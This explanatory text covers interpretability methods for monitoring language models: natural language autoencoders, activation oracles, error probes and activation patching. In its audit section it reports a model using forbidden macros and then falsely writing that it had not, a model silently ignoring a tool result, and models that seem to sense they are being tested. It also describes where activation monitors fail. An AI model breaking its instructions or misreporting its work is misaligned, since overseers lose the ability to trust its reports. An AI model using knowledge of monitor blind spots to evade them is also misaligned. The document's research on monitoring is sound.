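A language model's plans can be about anything, so researchers cannot list the possible plans in advance. One of the clearest examples of planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the end of the first line, before writing any of the second, it already represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit".

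Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). They used a tool that describes an activation in ordinary English, whereas the Jacobian lens mostly lists single words. At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. It also quoted a phrase, about a white jacket, that appeared nowhere in the text.

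### How a natural language autoencoder works

The tool is called a natural language autoencoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is a piece of text instead of a list of feature strengths. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers run a language model on some text and copy its activation h at one token, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
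2. The verbaliser, a second copy of the model, receives h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, a third copy cut off at the same layer, reads only z and produces a vector R(z).
4. Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor to bring R(z) closer to h.

The loss, which training tries to minimise, is the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

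over many activations, all rescaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary correction of its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions of the same activation and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

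If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the mean scores 0.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The team therefore first showed Claude Opus 4.5 many passages and asked what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They trained both parts on these guesses, which brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, this second stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

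The loss does not require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the initial training, the verbaliser produced garbled text while the FVE went up. A penalty for drifting too far from ordinary text now helps prevent this. The team also checked for hidden codes by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor relied mainly on meaning rather than exact wording.

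### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

To test whether the rhyme description reflected a plan that the model used, the team edited it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then passed both versions through the reconstructor. Subtracting one resulting vector from the other gives a direction, Δ, which represents the edit. They added it to the model's activation at the line break:

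h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. When α was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The plan may have more effect at another layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have captured it badly. A further test supports the first reason. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" when the team used the layer where the 2025 study had located the planning.

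Adding a "mouse" direction might only make the word "mouse" more likely, without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and added the resulting direction to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random direction, although the edit mentioned no particular number. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

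These plans are also modest. A rhyme is one word, chosen less than a line ahead, and the description at the line break listed several ways the verse might end. A monitor for the parcel robot would need to recover a choice of van and track it over many steps.

### Uses in audits

Anthropic first used the method to investigate its own models before release, usually comparing their behaviour with an instruction. In one test, the team gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. References to deception appeared only at the answer itself, which the team took as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.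 The team also found the early calculation with a separate method that traces the influence of individual features.

In a training run, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros (shortcuts that generate code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading whoever would grade the work, though the model's written text did not.

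The method has also helped to find the cause of an error. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote anything in it, as if the model had concluded that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

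In other audits, researchers looked for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, although the model never mentioned a suspicion. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations. These readings rose and fell as expected when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test.

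In a simulated blackmail scenario, however, the descriptions showed fewer signs of suspicion than the model's own written text. The team read only 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion often showed no sign of it. The robot's choice of van could be as easy to miss if it were readable at only a few tokens.

The choice of layer also matters. In one exercise, an AI auditor had to discover a specially trained model's hidden motive. The model was trying to do whatever it believed the scoring program used in training would reward. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. The autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned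 individual habits that came from the motive but not the motive itself.

### False descriptions that reconstruct well

Many of the statements in these descriptions are false. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a passage's theme were plausible given the text, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. The false claims were usually related to the passage. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

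True claims are more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them tends to harm the reconstruction more. Both signs help to identify true claims, but they are only tendencies, and the researchers established them for claims about the text, which anyone can check. A claim that the model plans to rhyme with "rabbit" or choose the Leeds van is about the model's internal state, so it cannot be checked against the text.

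Independent researchers tested how far good reconstruction depends on true descriptions. They trained natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using the code that Anthropic had released. For one of them, they told Claude to write false statements about each passage in place of its usual guesses. Another Claude model then judged the resulting descriptions:

| | Started from ordinary guesses | Started from false statements |
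|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false statements learned to reconstruct activations almost as well as the other one, though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even when training started from ordinary guesses, it improved the reconstruction but made the descriptions less accurate.

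A few correct details may account for much of this, in which case the rest of the text could be almost anything. The false descriptions still usually quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which concerns the last token, reached 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the passage in ways the reconstructor could learn to use.

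The loss itself allows for this. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Bristol" whenever the robot's network represented Leeds, and "Leeds" whenever it represented Bristol. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, every reconstruction would be as good as before and every statement about the destination would be false. In general, let s be any reversible substitution of words. If the verbaliser applies s to its description and the reconstructor undoes it, the result is

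R(s⁻¹(s(z))) = R(z)

so the loss does not change. Bembenek and Murray's network that read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 had the same problem. Rewording or translating the description would not expose the swap, because "Bristol" would still mean Bristol.

The initial training on honest guesses makes a complete swap unlikely, and the method can partly correct itself. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial guess, reinforcement learning removed it within 100 training steps. The sentence took up space and carried no information about the activation. But a high FVE means only that a description helps the reconstructor tell activations apart, so it should not count as evidence that a particular statement is true.

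Comparing models also suggests that a higher FVE doesn't guarantee more accurate descriptions. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the one for Qwen2.5-7B (0.61 against 0.70), but its descriptions were much more accurate, although a different model judged each set. The Qwen experiment used one small model and a fifth as many documents as Anthropic's standard setup, so its error rates may not apply to larger systems.

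### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It is trained on questions whose answers are known, for instance because the prompt told the other model what to talk about. For the parcel robot, an engineer could ask "Which van has the robot chosen?" instead of hoping that a general description would mention the van.

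However, an oracle's answer can come from the question instead of the activation. If an engineer asks whether the robot has chosen the Bristol van, the oracle might produce a plausible "yes" from the wording alone. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewordings of a question shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction. Their oracles also gave confident answers that were made up. Asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The team had trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, which probably made these problems worse.

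Starting an oracle from a trained verbaliser worked better than starting from an ordinary language model. But first training the model to reproduce the words just before the activation was simpler, often worked about as well, and took less compute.

### From audits to monitors

When a system's behaviour doesn't match the description of its plan, either the system has departed from the plan or the description is wrong, and a monitor has much less time than an auditor to work out which. Suppose the robot departs from its plan in 10 of 1,000 deliveries, and a tool misreads the plan 10% of the time. The monitor will catch about 9 of the departures but also raise about 99 false alarms in the other 990 deliveries, so only about one alarm in twelve will be real. Reading several tokens could reduce the false alarms if the tool's mistakes differ from token to token.

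A natural language autoencoder also requires a lot of computation. It generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so applying it to every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. A monitor for a long task would therefore have to describe only selected activations, or use a less compute-intensive method to decide when a full description is worthwhile.

Despite these problems, Anthropic sees a growing need to monitor activations directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 3, 2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can help within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Monitors that read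 only a model's outputs and written reasoning may therefore miss more problems. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations.

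## Detecting an error from a network's activations

Describing an activation in words is slow, and the descriptions are often partly false. A faster approach is to train a probe that reads the activation and outputs one number, an estimate of how likely it is that something has gone wrong. The network has already computed the activation, so the probe adds little computation and can run at every step. The hard part is making sure the number measures errors and not something that usually accompanies them.

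### Building an error probe

Suppose a language model in the parcel robot reads each order, reasons about it and chooses a van. An engineer could build a detector for wrong choices as follows:

1. Collect many runs, with several attempts at each order.
2. Label each run right or wrong by comparing the van with the order.
3. Choose which layer and which tokens to read.
4. Fit the probe on some of the orders and keep the rest for testing.
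5. Set the score at which the probe raises an alarm.
6. Test the probe on the remaining orders, then on new kinds of task.

The usual choice of probe is a logistic regression. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, use this form:

p = σ(w · (a − μ)/s + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the activation, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of each of its numbers over the training runs. Fitting sets the weights w and the constant b so that p is close to 1 for wrong runs and close to 0 for right ones. For example, with a rescaled activation of (1.5, −0.5), weights of (2, 1) and b = −1, z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is about 0.82. This is above a threshold of 0.6, so the probe would raise an alarm.

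Each step can go wrong, starting with labelling the answers as right or wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that 60.6% of a model's answers to school maths problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of its readable answers were correct. Many of the answers originally labelled as errors had therefore been cut off by the token limit, and a probe trained on those labels would partly detect long answers.

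Even with accurate labels, a probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones may instead learn to detect the model's own judgement of each answer, because that judgement is usually correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on cases where the model's judgement was wrong. Simple linear probes often rated wrong answers that the model had endorsed above correct answers that it had rejected. The test covered four models with up to 14 billion parameters, and only answers they had judged confidently. The result suggests that an error probe may be weakest on the mistakes that the model would also miss if asked to check.

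The tokens at which the probe reads activations determine whether it forecasts an error or checks a finished answer. Kirin first read the activations just before the line that gives the final answer. In 56% of the readable answers to one set of logic questions, the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then. A monitor that must stop the robot before it commits to a van has to read the activations earlier.

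Fitting and testing must also use different problems. An earlier version of Kirin's work built several examples from each item and split them at random, so examples from the same item ended up in both the training and test sets, which inflated the results. All attempts at the same order should go in the same set.

### Hard problems and failed attempts

Even with clean labels and a proper split, a probe can score well by recognising hard problems, without detecting anything about the attempt in progress. Suppose the robot tries two addresses ten times each. It fails once at the easy address and nine times at the hard one. A detector gives every attempt at the hard address a high score and every attempt at the easy one a low score. AUROC compares each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes, and ties count as half:

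| Failed attempt | Successful attempt | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard address | Easy address | 81 | 81 |
| Hard address | Hard address | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy address | Easy address | 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy address | Hard address | 1 | 0 |

The total is 90 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.90, but the detector cannot pick out the one successful attempt at the hard address.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as a formula:

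AUROC = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

Here λ is the fraction of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18, the score within problems is 0.5 and the score between problems is 81/82. If the test includes only one attempt at each problem, λ is 0, so even a high overall score gives no direct evidence about individual attempts.

Problem difficulty alone can predict very well whether an answer is correct. Bulut scored each of 192,315 answers by the DeepSeek-R1 model by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This score used nothing from the answer itself, but its AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that researchers had published for probes. Bulut also rebuilt a published type of probe that reads a model's activations after four tokens of reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.849 across problems but only 0.496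 among attempts at the same problem.

An engineer can check whether the probe improves on a baseline that uses only the question, or can compare the probe's outputs across attempts at the same problem. The second test requires many attempts, but it measures more directly whether a monitor could tell a wrong attempt from a right one.

Kirin's later experiments provide some evidence that correct and incorrect attempts differ internally. The experiments used a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe read the model's activations over only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only in answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. Given one correct and one incorrect answer to the same logic question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. This result comes from 73 pairs, and the same test was inconclusive on school maths and on a second version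 of the model. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well, so the text already contained much of the information.

Other comparisons with text show a similarly small advantage for activations. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, detected wrong answers to hard maths problems from activations with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using eleven simple features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77–0.78. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt.

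That last paper also gives a reason to expect this. The model itself determines whether it refuses a request, so its activations must encode the refusal. But whether an answer is correct depends on how it relates to the world, and the model need not represent that relation. The postcode misread as "BS1", discussed earlier, is an example.

### The Knowing-Saying Gap

Goel and colleagues reduced the effect of difficulty by comparing two versions of the same task. In their August 2026 study, they gave language models arithmetic problems with two to four steps, with the earlier steps already answered. In some versions, they replaced one of these answers with a wrong one without telling the model. They made 1,400 runs from 500 problems, and 900 of those runs contained a wrong answer.

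Suppose an early step asks how many parcels there are in 4 crates of 6. The correct answer is 24, and the corrupted answer might be 25 (off by one), 10 (adding instead of multiplying) or 240 (ten times too large). The other two kinds of error were a wrong unit, such as hours instead of minutes, and a wrong percentage, such as 75% instead of 25%. Any later steps already in the text then used the wrong value.

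The study covered five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, although two of the five were the same model with extended reasoning turned off and on. A probe on the last token detected corruption almost perfectly in all of them:

| Model | Probe: is the context corrupted? | Best measure from word probabilities | Probe: will the corruption spoil the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
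| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, extended reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The result held up in two checks. Keeping whole problems out of the training data changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. A probe trained on four kinds of error and tested on the fifth still scored above 0.91 in every case.

Most of the signal appeared in the first layer, which raised the probe's AUROC from chance by about 0.4. An early layer can therefore carry a strong sign of an error already in the text. However, the clean and corrupted versions also differed in digits, size and length, so the early signal may partly reflect unusual numbers rather than a check of the arithmetic.

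The models' own statements gave no useful warning. Without extended reasoning, no model expressed doubt in any of its 258 runs. When the researchers asked for a confidence score, the models gave one of two extreme scores, and wrong answers were about equally common at both.

The last column of the table, which covers only corrupted runs, matters most for repair. It shows that the probe does not give higher scores to runs in which the corruption turned a right final answer into a wrong one. A probe that gave every clean run 0.01 and every corrupted run 0.99 would separate the two groups perfectly, but its scores could not show which corrupted runs will recover. The models without extended reasoning solved only 23–31% of the clean problems, so there were probably few right answers for the corruption to change, and these estimates are less certain than the ones for detection.

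Extended reasoning left detection almost unchanged, but Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 27.9% to 1.2% on corrupted problems and from 29.1% to 12.8% on clean ones. Replies to corrupted problems averaged only about 90 tokens, which is very short for extended reasoning, so something other than the reasoning may have caused the drop.

Goel and colleagues then let the probe trigger three kinds of correction:

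- Asking the model to recheck its work.
- Replacing the earlier step, by having the model generate it again and continue from the new version.
- Branching and picking, by generating several versions of the next step and keeping the one with the lowest error score.

In 65 runs of Qwen2.5-3B, the results were:

| Correction | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a recheck | 0 | 0 |
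| Replacing the earlier step | 21 | 16 |
| Branching and picking | 4 | 1 |

Branching and picking was the safest method that had any effect. On Llama-3.1-8B it rescued four answers and broke none, but the runs took about ten times as much compute. Replacing the earlier step gave a slightly larger net gain on Qwen2.5-3B but broke 16 answers. Its success also depended on the kind of error. It rescued seven answers and broke one when the unit was wrong, but rescued two and broke four when the percentage was wrong. These groups contained only 9 to 16 runs each, so the differences are only suggestive.

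Replacing the step also reduced the share of corrupted runs that the probe flagged from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not rise to match. A lower error score is therefore not proof of a repair. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the new step was often wrong too, since these models made many mistakes even without corruption.

### Probe scores over the course of reasoning

A model produces an activation at every token, so a monitor can track the probe's score throughout the reasoning. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, neither the highest single score nor the fraction of steps above the threshold predicted failure, though they had expected the fraction to be the better predictor.

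A more detailed summary of the scores worked better in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, a study first released in May 2026. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues used probes on seven reasoning models to predict harmful replies and wrong answers to maths problems. The probes combined evidence from all the tokens so far, mostly by keeping the highest value of each internal measurement. The researchers then described the resulting curve of scores by features such as its trend, how much it fluctuated and where it settled, and trained a second classifier on those features.

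Probes were much better at predicting harmful replies when they combined tokens, with an AUROC of about 0.92, compared with an average of 0.72 for probes that read one token at a time. The score of a probe that read one token at a time changed by 0.26 on average from each token to the next.

Maths errors were harder to predict. A single combined score had an AUROC of 0.66–0.76 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.31–0.76 on GSM8K, a set of school problems. An AUROC of 0.31 is worse than guessing. It means the probe usually rated right answers as more likely to be wrong than the answers that were wrong. Faulty labels explain part of the poor result for one model, which often got the format of its answers wrong.

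Features of the curve raised AUROC by about 0.06 on MATH and 0.20 on GSM8K when the second classifier was trained on other examples from the same dataset. The gains were largest where the original probe was weakest. Some of that improvement may come from reversing the probe's scores, which would turn an AUROC of 0.31 into 0.69. A classifier trained on MATH scored 0.187 lower on GSM8K than one trained on GSM8K. In the other direction, the loss was only 0.033.

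Maths errors could be predicted almost as well from the first 5% of the reasoning as from any longer portion, while predictions of harmful replies kept improving as the models wrote more. Chrabąszcz and colleagues think that faulty mathematical reasoning becomes unstable almost at once. Bulut's results suggest that the classifier may instead mainly measure how hard the problem is, in which case most of the information is available before the reasoning starts. Comparing attempts at the same problem would help distinguish the two explanations.

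### When the inputs change

A probe that works on the training tasks can fail on new ones. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two language models write programs and judge whether their own programs were correct. They trained probes to predict whether each judgement was right. On the programming-contest puzzles used for training, the probes' AUROC was 0.70 for one model and 0.83 for the other. On practical tasks that required software libraries, it was 0.48 for both, no better than guessing.

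Changing only the programming language lowered scores less. The score of the probe for Qwen3-Coder fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Campos and colleagues then used a form of activation patching to find six directions that controlled the model's verdict, and trained a probe on those alone. The new probe's score fell only from 0.76 to 0.73. The method had no clear advantage on the other model, gpt-oss, so it is not yet a general solution.

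Probes that predicted whether the program itself was correct worked better when the task changed, but largely because they detected problems that the model tended to fail. When the language changed, they scored only 0.58–0.64 among programs for the same problem. They could help an engineer decide which problems need testing, but were poor at choosing between two attempts at the same problem.

Training probes on more varied data may help them transfer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes for true statements failed to transfer when trained on one task, but transferred better when trained on more than 40 datasets.

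Input length can matter as much as the kind of task. The Google DeepMind team behind *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* wanted to detect users asking for help with cyberattacks. These probes detect misuse by people, not the model's own mistakes, but a monitor for long tasks could run into the same problem. The team trained most of its probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests hidden in very large collections of code:

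| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over a long prompt fails because it dilutes the signal. If the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 1 and the other 899,900 tokens score 0, the average is about 0.0001, but the average over any ten consecutive tokens within the request is still 1. One bad step in a robot's day-long run could likewise have almost no effect on the average.

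Taking the highest score risks false alarms, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One of the team's other designs missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts avoided both problems but cost 22 times as much. Disguised attacks remained hard for every method to detect. When another model rewrote attacks as part of a story, the ten-token probe missed 42% of them.

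### When the model changes

Companies also update their models but may keep the same probe. Duan, in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (June 2026), measured how this affects probes on two models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests that the model should refuse, but not the model's own errors.

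Duan trained each probe on the original model, then tested the unchanged probe after the model was updated. The combinations of model, monitored property, update, layer and repeated training run gave 2,520 test cells. A cell counted as a large loss if the probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused large losses in only 1–3% of cells. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, caused them in 43–54%. After fine-tuning, about one probe in seven had an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan considered unusable; none did after quantization. The worst results came from fine-tuning a model that was already quantized.

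Losses also varied with the property being monitored. Probes for personal information had large losses in 57% of cells, compared with 8% for refusal probes. Some of the fine-tuning had specifically changed how the models handled personal information, which may explain part of the difference.

The losses were partly predictable before anyone tested the updated model. Duan trained a predictor on facts such as the kind of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. When an engineer could recheck only 30% of the cells, the cells this predictor selected included up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses than those selected by simpler methods. However, the predictor did not clearly beat a table of past averages at ranking cells for a model missing from its training data.

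Repairing the probe took surprisingly little work. Fine-tuning had mostly moved the relevant information to different directions, as in the earlier example where "torn label" ended up in the direction that "wet box" used to have. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a linear map A from the new activations a to the old ones. Duan could then apply the old probe to A·a instead of a.

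In a test of 216 cells, this repaired all 111 that needed it. The standard was fairly lenient, requiring only that a repair recover half the lost AUROC, but many recovered much more. Probes for personal information returned to an AUROC of 0.853–0.861, from an original 0.855. The method requires a copy of the old model, and it restores only what the old probe could detect. If fine-tuning gave the robot a new way to choose the wrong van, the engineer would still need examples of the new failure.

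### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate and up-to-date probe has the same problem as the plan-reading tools described earlier: when errors are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose the robot takes 10,000 steps and 100 of them are wrong. The probe detects 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound steps:

| | Wrong steps | Sound steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
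| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, or about 15%. If r is the share of steps that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

r·d / (r·d + (1 − r)·f)

At the same detection rate, the probe would have to flag no more than about 0.9% of sound steps for at least half of its alarms to mark actual errors. AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common errors are.

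The threshold should therefore depend on how rare errors are. Goel and colleagues normally set it where the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate was largest, which weights both rates equally whether errors make up half the steps or one in a thousand. The Gemini team gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare.

False alarms are especially harmful when they trigger automatic corrections. If a correction fixed 30% of the wrong steps it was applied to and spoiled 10% of the correct ones, the 585 alarms would lead to 27 repairs and about 50 new errors.

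A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If its error rates matched the probe's and its mistakes were independent, it would confirm 81 of the real alarms and about 25 of the false ones, so about three-quarters of the remaining alarms would be real. But two checks on the same model may make mistakes on the same inputs. The Gemini team used a related method, with the probe handling clear cases and a separate language model handling uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the estimates were very uncertain.

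### What an engineer still has to find out

A probe can correctly detect an error without identifying the step that failed. Goel and colleagues' probe detected that an earlier answer was corrupted, but not which one, and they list finding the step as future work. Subhnil and colleagues trained probes to find the step after which a maths solution could no longer succeed. No single probe did better than a rule that always guessed a point late in the solution.

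The alarm also doesn't identify the cause of the failure, and the best response depends on the cause. Subhnil and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. If the robot can't handle an order at all, a person should take over. If it might succeed on a second attempt, it can try again. If it was performing correctly until one bad step, it needs to go back to the point before that step.

A probe trained only on right and wrong answers did not separate these cases reliably, and it detected some much better than others. In the larger of the two models tested, it rated 81% of the answers spoiled by one bad step as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the answers that could still have succeeded on another attempt. A differently trained probe that read the same activations put the two kinds in the opposite order.

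Finally, detecting an error does not reveal the right answer. If the depot had only two vans, knowing that the robot had chosen the wrong one would be enough to correct the choice, but with ten vans, nine possibilities remain.

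## Locating the part of the computation that failed

Once a probe has raised an alarm, an engineer still has to find out what to fix. If the parcel robot has chosen the Bristol van for a Leeds parcel, they can ask three questions about where the fault lies:

- In time, which step of the robot's reasoning went wrong?
- In the network, which layers, attention heads or neurons produced the wrong result at that step?
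- In the training data, which examples taught the network to behave this way?

Answering one question does not answer the others. Anthropic's researchers found the badly translated training examples behind Opus 4.6's Russian answers, but they could not tell from that alone which weights the examples had changed. Finding the step that failed is hard even when the steps are written down, as the low scores on recorded agent runs showed. Researchers search inside the network mostly by swapping activations between runs or removing parts and watching what happens.

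### Activation patching

Activation patching compares three runs of the same model:

1. In the clean run, the model receives an input that it handles correctly. Researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they change the input so that the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but replace one activation with the saved one, then let the later layers continue from there.

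The result is the fraction of the lost probability that the replacement recovers:

recovered fraction = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Suppose the robot gives "Leeds" a probability of 0.80 when the label is clear and 0.10 when it is smudged. Copying the clean activation into layer 12 at the last token of the postcode raises the probability to 0.45. The recovered fraction is (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.5.

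Information stays in the residual stream, so restoring layer 11 or layer 13 might also recover half. The fractions for different layers can add up to much more than 1, so the fraction for layer 12 does not measure its share of the computation.

Causal tracing applies the method to facts. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then restore activations one token and layer at a time, which produces a grid of scores. In practice they restore several neighbouring layers at once, so a high score points to a region of the network.

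### Restoring the answer and finding the fault

A high recovered fraction shows that the clean activation carries information that later layers can use to produce the right answer, but the part that held the activation may not be the part that failed. In causal tracing, researchers damage the input, yet the highest recovered fraction may come from a middle layer that worked properly on the damaged information it received.

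The robot's network could mislead an engineer in the same way. Suppose an early layer misreads "LS1" as "BS1", and layer 12 then correctly maps BS1 to the Bristol van. Restoring layer 12 would bring back "Leeds", but retraining it would not correct the misreading in the early layer.

Patching also requires a successful run. After a real failure the engineer has only the failed run, so they must find a similar input that the model handles correctly, such as a sharper photograph of the same label. If the two inputs differ in other ways, patching may transfer those differences too.

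A component's effect can also depend on the token's position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that existing methods for finding circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together) treat a component as equally relevant at every position. In "from Bristol to Leeds", an attention head might help at "Leeds" and do harm at "Bristol", and an average over both positions could hide the harm. The paper therefore scores each position separately. It also marks the stretches of text that play the same role in different examples, because their length can vary. A postcode, for instance, may take up two tokens in one order and four in another.

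### Editing facts where tracing finds them

In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used causal tracing to choose where to edit a model's knowledge. Averaged over many facts, the tracing scores pointed to early-to-middle MLP layers, which process each token separately. Their method, ROME, changes one weight matrix in one of these layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

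ROME treats the matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, the pattern for a subject, into a value that carries information about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, W has to turn the Space Needle's key into a new value v*. The simplest change that does this is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*, and keys perpendicular to k produce the same values as before. Real keys overlap, so ROME also uses statistics about other subjects to limit side effects.

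These edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stores its facts. Hase and colleagues tested that conclusion on individual facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, a fact that scores highly at layer 6 should be easier to edit there than one that scores poorly.

They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and edited it separately at nine layers. They scored each edit by dividing the rise in the probability of the new, false answer by the largest possible rise. An edit that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 would score 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

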